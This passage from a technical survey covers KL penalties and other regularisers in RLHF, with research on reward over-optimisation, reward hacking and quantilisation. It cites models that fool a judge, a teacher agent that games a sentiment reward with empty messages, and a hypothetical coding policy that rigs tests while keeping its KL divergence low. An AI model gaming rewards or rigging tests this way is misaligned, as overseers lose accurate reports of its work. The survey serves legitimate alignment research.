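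These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β restrains the policy more strongly in some implementations than in others. *A Comedy of Estimators* also found that raising β made the final models worse under both stable combinations. Some of the advantage of putting k1 in the reward could therefore come from weaker restraint rather than a more accurate gradient. Comparing runs that end at the same measured divergence would help separate the two explanations.

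The evidence for dropping the penalty has the same problem. Ivison and colleagues built their system on open-instruct, a software library that, according to Lambert, applies the penalty in the loss. Their finding that a small penalty lowers reward may therefore depend partly on that implementation.

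## Does the penalty improve true performance or only decide where training stops?

Training with a KL penalty usually ends closer to the reference policy than training without one. A policy that has moved less has had less opportunity to exploit errors in the proxy reward, so a penalised policy may be better only because it stopped closer to the reference. If so, a designer could get the same benefit without a penalty by measuring the divergence during training and stopping at the same point. To separate the two effects, we have to test whether a policy trained with the penalty has a higher true reward than one trained without it and stopped at the same divergence from the reference.

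### What theory predicts at equal divergence

The tilted policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence from the reference. Whether unpenalised training can match it depends on the path training takes. Repeated trust-region updates pass through the tilted policies one after another, so stopping early gives exactly the policy that some penalty weight would give.

Ordinary gradient ascent takes a different route. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each of the answers A, B and C. Gradient ascent changes each score in proportion to the answer's current probability, so it raises B, which is already fairly common, faster than the rare C. The table uses the earlier example in which the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −0.4:

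| | A, B, C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| No penalty, one trust-region step | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| No penalty, gradient ascent stopped early | 0.357, 0.556, 0.087 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The penalised policy has more proxy reward than the gradient-ascent policy but less true reward, because the proxy reward for C is wrong. If it were right, the penalised policy would be better, with a reward of 0.81 against 0.73. In theory, then, the penalty guarantees an advantage only in proxy reward, and its effect on true reward has to be measured by experiment.

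### The over-optimisation curves

Later work builds on the measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

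The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL and a gold score of zero at the start, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ by method. In both formulas, a determines the early gain and b determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score, and the gain would fall to zero by 148 nats. Lowering b to 0.35 would move the peak to 41 nats and raise the gain there to 2.2. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed in reinforcement learning.

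The formulas are empirical, and the second cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty weights. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as theory predicts, but made no measurable difference to the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalised runs settled at different points on the same curve of gold score against divergence, an effect Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, which is a drawback for anyone who judges progress by the proxy. They ran all their other experiments without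 it.

### How far the 2022 result reaches

Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Their unpenalised runs still had PPO's trust region, which indirectly slows drift from the initial policy. The experiment therefore compares a trust region alone with a trust region plus a penalty. They did not know why the trust region seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

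Another limitation is that the gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that people would not make. The set-up also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

The gold score at a given divergence also depends on the training method. It rose and then fell over far fewer nats with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, which adds divergence without adding optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak. The early-stopping result therefore applies only to different penalty weights within PPO, and another training method could still do better at the same divergence.

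The rise and fall also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. DPO and its relatives IPO and SLiC train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the penalty weight β built into the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested each method on summarisation models of three sizes at seven values of β, using GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, which also kept divergence lower at the same β. None of these methods can run without β, so the study has no unpenalised runs to compare.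 It does show that models can still over-optimise when the penalty is too weak.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The designer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the reference policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to reward. Any policy with a divergence budget of K nats then satisfies

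gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses a general inequality: for any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference. Let f be t times the answer's reward above the mean, for any positive t. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

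gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2K).

The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ · √(2 · log N) above the mean.

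If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, then 2pM is 6,000 and log(6,001) is about 8.7. The bound is 2.0 at 2 nats of divergence and 4.0 at 8 nats, and it stops rising at about 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2. With ten times as many comparisons, it stops rising at only 11.0 nats, where it is 4.7.

The 8.7 nats are an upper limit on the useful budget, not a recommended setting. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes close to the bound when M is very large. It compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. In the example, the set has about 775 answers, of which about eight are relevant to a prompt. Picking the best of eight takes about 2 nats and gains about 1.4 standard deviations, a third of the bound. Another choice of comparisons might do better, so the useful budget in this example could be anywhere from 2 to 8.7 nats.

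The bound levels off, whereas the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured fell. In this model, if the proxy equals the expected true reward given the data, raising it also raises the true reward on average. Falling gold scores therefore mean that trained reward models are worse than ideal estimates from the same comparisons. The bound also holds for every policy within the budget, whether a penalty or early stopping kept it there. It is an upper bound on the gain, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound for correlated proxies.

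Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. They repeated this with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers, which approximates the tilted policy. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the fits explained these shares of the variation:

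| Peak gain grows with | Variation explained (%) |
| --- | --- |
| √(log M) | 99.2 |
| log M | 99.0 |
| √M | 80.3 |
| M | 57.1 |

The result rules out fast growth with the amount of data, but it barely distinguishes the predicted formula from plain log M. The predicted formula fitted slightly better for the larger proxies. When random noise changed a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

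The experiment measured the height of the peak but did not test whether the peak occurs at log(1 + 2pM) nats. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so a designer cannot yet use the formula to set a budget. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so their work does not change what the 2022 experiment showed about choosing between a penalty and early stopping.

### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference policy during training provides stronger evidence that the form of the regulariser matters. In the ideal case, training for k periods with a reset between them is equivalent to using a smaller penalty weight of β/k, so the smaller weight should work just as well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the smaller weight did not work as well as resetting.

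They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model of 8 billion parameters as the gold standard. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
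| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

These win rates don't control for divergence from the initial model. For the smaller Pythia model, though, Ackermann and colleagues also plotted the gold score against that divergence. Resets outperformed every fixed penalty weight they tried, including weaker ones.

Two further tests check the ideal equivalence directly. Under that equivalence, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should roughly match a run without resets at β = 0.06 after 1,200 steps. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The second test kept the original reference and lowered the weight to β/2 in the second period, β/3 in the third, and so on. This did better than a constant weight but not as well as resets.

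Their explanation is that errors in the proxy reward are often narrow peaks, where a slight change to an answer greatly changes its score. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers. Training past that point seems to move the policy from narrow peaks to broader ones, so the next period starts where the proxy is more reliable. Longer periods worked better but took many more training steps.

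A simpler explanation for some of the difference could be how Ackermann and colleagues apply the penalty. They put it in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator does not have the tilted policy as its optimum, so the equivalence with a smaller β may not apply to their runs. The experiment also compares one kind of penalty with another, so it shows that the gold score at a given divergence can depend on the regulariser, but not that an ordinary penalty beats early stopping.

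### Penalising steep gradients

If narrow peaks are the problem, a designer can discourage them directly. Gradient regularisation drops the reference policy and maximises

E[proxy reward] − c · ‖gradient of expected proxy reward‖²

where c sets the strength. The gradient is taken with respect to the network's parameters, so the penalty is large wherever a small change to the network would change the reward a lot. To estimate its effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gives the correction. This makes each policy update about two and a half times slower, but generating the answers takes far longer than either update.

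Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes smoothly, which lets them link the proxy's steepness to its errors. Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by at most 0.1, but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. The proxy then greatly overestimates how likely people are to prefer the answer it scores higher. By their formula, if a tenth of the policy's answer pairs are like this, the proxy's prediction loss is at least 0.037 nats above the minimum. The full argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not describe a language model. A proxy could also have a broad peak in the wrong place, and gradient regularisation might then make reward hacking worse.

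They compared the methods on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano providing the preference labels and also judging the results. They tuned the strength of each regulariser and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. The table gives the percentage of answers preferred to the reference answers:

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
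| No regulariser | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but the comparison between the KL penalty and no regulariser is more relevant to early stopping. The penalised models did better than the unregularised ones by 4 to 9 percentage points. Although Ackermann and colleagues did not match these runs on divergence, the gap is evidence against the 2022 result, because if the penalty only decided where training stopped, both kinds of run would follow the same curve and their best points would be equally good.

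This comparison is not conclusive. Ackermann and colleagues tried two to five penalty weights for each model and kept the best, so the penalised runs had more chances to do well. The stopping rule can also miss an unpenalised run's peak if the run passes it quickly. When the team repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new random seeds, the penalised win rates ranged from 25% to 39%.

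The benefit of the penalty also depended on the reward. When a rule checked answers to school mathematics problems, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52% accuracy without a regulariser, 44% with a KL penalty and 56% with gradient regularisation. When a small language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a regulariser learned to fool the judge and finished with 2% accuracy, compared with 56% under the penalty and 68% under gradient regularisation. These scores are from the end of training. The smaller model's accuracy without a regulariser peaked early and then fell, so early stopping would have recovered at least part of the loss.

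### Anchoring to the initial and current policies

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combine the penalty and the trust region in one objective:

E[r] − β · ( α · KL(π‖π_init) + (1−α) · KL(π‖π_now) )

Here π_init is the initial policy, π_now is the current one, and α between 0 and 1 divides the penalty between them. They prove that the two penalties amount to a single penalty towards a policy proportional to π_init^α · π_now^(1−α). This combined reference moves as training goes on, which lets the policy reach good answers that the initial model rarely gave. The best next policy is

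π_next ∝ π_init^α · π_now^(1−α) · exp(r/β)

This has the same form as the weighted-sum step that Abdolmaleki and colleagues analysed for offline learning, and repeating it also leads to an ordinary tilted policy, here with penalty weight αβ. As with resets, a smaller β would give the same ideal result, so any advantage in true reward must come from how real training gets there.

He and colleagues first added the combined penalty to PPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpful dialogue. The new version won 59% of comparisons with standard PPO, and 60% when it also kept PPO's clipping rule. Both versions achieved more reward for a given amount of divergence. However, the same language model supplied the training reward and judged the results, so the experiment did not separately measure true reward. In 2022, the ordinary penalty also achieved more proxy reward at equal divergence,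 but it did not improve the gold score. The new versions also used a different learning rate and fewer updates per batch.

Their main method, DAR, trains the model to imitate its own sampled answers, with more weight on answers that earn high rewards or that have become less likely than they were under the initial policy. DAR also achieved more reward than the standard methods at each level of divergence, but He and colleagues measured its divergence from the moving reference, which can make a policy look much closer to the initial policy than it is. In the running example with β = 1 and α = 0.25, training with the combined penalty converges to the policy that answers C 91% of the time. That policy is 2.5 nats from the initial one but only 0.07 nats from the moving reference.

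Separate judges also preferred DAR. GPT-4 Turbo favoured its answers over the initial model's 92% of the time on average across three tasks, compared with 85% for GRPO, the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods. Most of the gap came from summarisation, and on the harmlessness task the two were almost equal. With newer models and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR won 83% of the time and the best standard method won 77%. These comparisons don't match the methods on divergence, so DAR may have done better partly because it moved further from the initial model.

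Lowering α, which weakens the pull towards the initial policy, improved DAR's results up to a point. At α = 0, where the current policy is the only anchor, answers became needlessly long and 8% lacked an end-of-answer marker. Some pull towards the initial policy was therefore useful in these runs, though stopping the α = 0 run sooner might also have avoided the problem.

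## Can a policy stay close and still behave badly?

Two papers from 2024 describe conditions under which a policy can behave very badly even if its divergence from the reference is kept small. In one, the proxy reward has enormous errors on a few rare answers. In the other, the reference policy imitates trusted people, as language models do, and so gives some probability to things those people would never do. The over-optimisation experiments had suggested that a small divergence would be a safeguard, because true reward began to fall only after the policy had moved some way from the reference.

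### Enormous errors on rare answers

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether a policy can stay close to the reference and still behave badly then depends on how often the reference policy's answers have very large errors. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

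Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Each of these answers has an error of at least t, so average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more. If q is the old probability and p the new one, the divergence is

KL = p · log(p/q) + (1−p) · log( (1−p)/(1−q) )

At t = 10,000, one answer in a thousand has an error above t, and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. At t = 1,000,000, only one answer in 100,000 does, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. The gain in proxy reward is at least 10 in both cases, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

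The gain of 10 could be any number. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward and any positive limit on divergence, some policy achieves that reward within that limit. Raising the penalty weight β does not help, because the penalised objective has no maximum for any β. The tilted policy that would maximise it exists only if the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is finite, and with a heavy tail the sum is always infinite.

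Such a policy gains almost nothing in true reward. Nearly all its answers still follow the reference, and if the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward approaches the reference's as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name overstates the theorem, in which the policy ends up no better than the reference but not much worse either. To be much worse, its rare departures from the reference would have to do extreme harm, and the light-tailed assumption rules that out.

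Training may never find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for true reward to grow as well. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a target, like the controller that Ziegler and colleagues built. Under such a method, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making the rare errors larger without adding divergence, whereas improving its ordinary answers uses up some of the divergence allowed.

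Bounding the reward removes the problem but can create another. If a trading program's reward cannot fall below a fixed limit, the program receives no additional penalty for losses beyond that limit.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

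Independence matters because the tilt multiplies each answer's probability by exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward rises exactly as much as if the designer had trained on it directly. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, setting β to 0.25 raises the mean of each by 4. The divergence is 16 nats, and half of it comes from raising the error, which doesn't improve the answers.

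The result can fail when the proxy's error depends on the true reward, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks mediocre answers with large positive errors, because an error of 7 is far more common than a true reward of 8. The selected answers never average more than 1 in true reward.

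Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one for 1% of answers would move the policy about 13 nats from the reference and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

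The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent, they would not produce the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. The features that push a score too high may also make the answer worse.

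### Penalising large ratios

Laidlaw and colleagues had argued that the χ² divergence guards against heavy-tailed errors better than KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a wider family, the Rényi divergences:

D_a(π‖π_ref) = 1/(a−1) · log Σ π_ref(y) · ( π(y)/π_ref(y) )^a

The order a is greater than 1. As it approaches 1, the formula approaches the KL divergence, and at order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Higher orders give more weight to answers that have become much more common. For the heavy-tailed example, the cost in nats of adding 10 to the average proxy reward is:

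| | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward, if the probability of a value above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not the 1/t² tail in the example. With that tail, the order-2 divergence needed for a given gain stays the same as the errors exploited get rarer, and only a higher-order divergence increases. A designer therefore needs some idea of how heavy the tail is.

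They tested the idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Common open reward models also appeared roughly light-tailed, so they made the tail heavy by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of answers. They used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. With the KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, whereas it rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

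All the runs used β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same policies, so the same β restrains the policy more, which may explain some of the stability.

### Faults close to the reference

Neither light tails nor a different divergence helps much when the reference policy already does the wrong thing often. In the running example, a policy that always answers A diverges from the reference by only 0.36 nats. If a faulty proxy scored A highest, the policy could answer A every time even under a very tight limit on divergence.

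*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs a similar case with two proxies for the same true reward, which averages 0.31 under the base policy. Optimising one proxy raised the true reward to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. Optimising the other, whose worst error was on an output easily reached from the base policy, lowered the true reward from the start. A method with a budget of only 2 ended with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

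### An imitation and the people it imitates

A designer may trust certain people's behaviour but have no exact copy of it to use as a reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that the reference policy is then only a prediction of what those people would do, so a policy can stay close to it and still behave differently from them.

Suppose the trusted people never take a certain harmful action, but their imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because the imitator has too little data to rule the action out. The divergence from the people to the imitator, KL(π_people‖π_ref), is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the new policy sometimes does something they never do. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does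 not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies close to a third can still be far from each other.

Training an imitator on recorded behaviour reduces KL(π_people‖π_ref), which barely penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to actions missing from the record. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability. In the example, a policy that always takes the harmful action has a KL divergence from π_ref of log 200, or 5.3 nats.

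### Little constraint in new situations

Better imitation might seem to solve the problem, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves an opening. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction by a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The argument runs as follows:

1. The imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the people's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more, and programs that predict the record well gain weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average.
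2. Take any of these programs and any event that has never happened. Modify the program so that it behaves as before until the event occurs, and afterwards pursues nearly the highest reward possible.
3. The modification adds Δ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event, a search for good actions and a number that sets the search's target.
4. The original and modified programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of data has separated them. The modified programs together keep a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
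5. When the event occurs, the agent can switch to reward-seeking for the rest of its life. The imitator already gives that behaviour a probability of about 2^(−Δ), so the total divergence is at most about 0.69 · Δ nats.

If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the switch would add at most 69 nats to the KL divergence, no matter how long the agent kept acting. Over 10,000 actions, that averages at most 0.007 nats per action.

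More data barely helps, because it tightens the limit only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

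The theorem is about reward, and it is cause for alarm only if we also assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it by taking control of how people reward it. If the reward were right, getting nearly all of it would be harmless.

Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. A limit on total variation would be worse, even with the trusted people themselves as the reference. A total variation limit of 0.01 would allow a policy to take a catastrophic action 1% of the time when those people never take it, whereas any finite limit on KL would rule that action out.

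### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's side. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side, with Mixtral as its reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies between 0 and 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

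An ordinary penalty worked badly because it either had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy or was so strong that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network whose total divergence over an episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to send empty messages. The student tends to reply with empty messages too, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could reliably get the student to do this. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which increased its reward by fitting more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it succeeded only some of the time, but used almost its whole budget on the same strategy. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages, because after several empty messages Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing adds very little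 divergence.

A divergence of 10 nats lets a policy always do something the reference does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, although nobody could measure that directly.

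GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the teachers in pairs. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair, with margins of error of 2 to 5 points:

| | Better (%) | More complex or unpredictable (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7 | 14.3 |

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small KL divergence. The theorem also needs policies with nearly maximal reward to be simple because they maximise reward, and the experiment did not confirm this. Silence is probably the best strategy here, but it would be simple under any reward. The experiment also included no unprecedented event, and Mixtral only loosely resembles an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues discarded one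 of their four 10-nat agents because it had earned much less reward than the others, so the results show what successful optimisation does but not how often training succeeds.

### Total and per-token budgets

In longer episodes with the same total divergence budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in the shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats and more frequent when it was 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

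Suppose switching to a bad strategy adds 9 nats of divergence from the reference policy at the start and 0.01 nats per token afterwards. The average is 0.045 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.011 over 10,000 tokens. A developer who watches only the average would think the longer run is safer, even though a larger share of it follows the bad strategy.

A total budget of 20 nats, spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, allows only 0.002 nats per token, which could rule out useful changes of style or method. A cap on the divergence at each token would block a switch that needs a large divergence at one token. But a cap of 0.1 nats would still allow 1,000 nats over the same text, so a policy could reach the bad strategy through many small steps.

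### Phrasing and plans

Because the divergence of a text is a sum over its tokens, a KL penalty can restrain phrasing more than plans. Imagine a coding model that writes an honest solution 99% of the time and rigs the tests 1% of the time. A new policy rigs the tests every time, but words everything as the reference would once it had chosen that plan. Its divergence splits into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(plans) + average KL(text given the plan)

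The second part is zero and the first is log 100, so the total is 4.6 nats however long the program is. Suppose another policy doesn't cheat but writes in a slightly friendlier tone, which adds 0.02 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 20 nats, more than four times the total for cheating. A policy can therefore write fluent, natural text while carrying out a plan that nobody wants.

The penalty does discourage plans that the reference almost never follows. If the reference rigged the tests once in a billion attempts, a policy that rigged them every time would incur a penalty of about 21 nats. But the penalty depends on how rare a plan is, not on how much harm it does, and a plan that is rare in general may be common in the situations where it increases reward.

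### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one as the reference policy. A Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the people it imitates, so an action gets some probability if any plausible hypothesis gives it some. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

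For example, suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.10 and 0, and another gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With equal weights, the average is 0.85, 0.125 and 0.025. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0. These add up to 0.90, and it asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

If the true description of the people is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people never take, so no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take that action. A designer can make the set as likely as desired to include the true description by admitting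 more hypotheses, but this leads to more disagreement among them and therefore more requests for help.

Those requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite over an infinite future. The larger obstacle is that the method ranks all possible programs by their weight, which no computer can do. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation, so they ran no experiments. An ensemble of models could replace the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might not include the hypothesis that matters. Staying close to people would also limit how far the agent could surpass them.

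### Quantilisation

Quantilisation is a related proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in the reference's proportions. In the running example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −0.4 for A, B and C, this gives:

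| | A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| q = 0.3 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| q = 0.1 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| q = 0.05 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | −0.40 |

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference. The expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of, is therefore at most 1/q times what the reference would cause. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this property earns more proxy reward.

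A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser does. Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million. A 0.01-quantiliser can raise this to at most one in 10,000, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could cause the disaster 38% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the bound is useful. If the proxy never underestimates the true reward, and overestimates it by at most k on average for the demonstrated behaviour, the quantiliser's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, its true reward is at most 0.1 below its proxy reward. But if the proxy can also underestimate without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

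Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the human attempts with the highest proxy scores. The quantilisers beat agents that simply maximised the proxy in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantiliser did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

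The bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum proxy score for selecting an answer eventually brings the average true reward back to that of the reference policy. A quantiliser with a small q selects answers in this way.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to choose q. As q falls, performance seems to improve while the risk grows, until the policy fails, possibly suddenly. In the running example, the proxy reward rises at every step while the true reward falls from 0.77 to −0.40.

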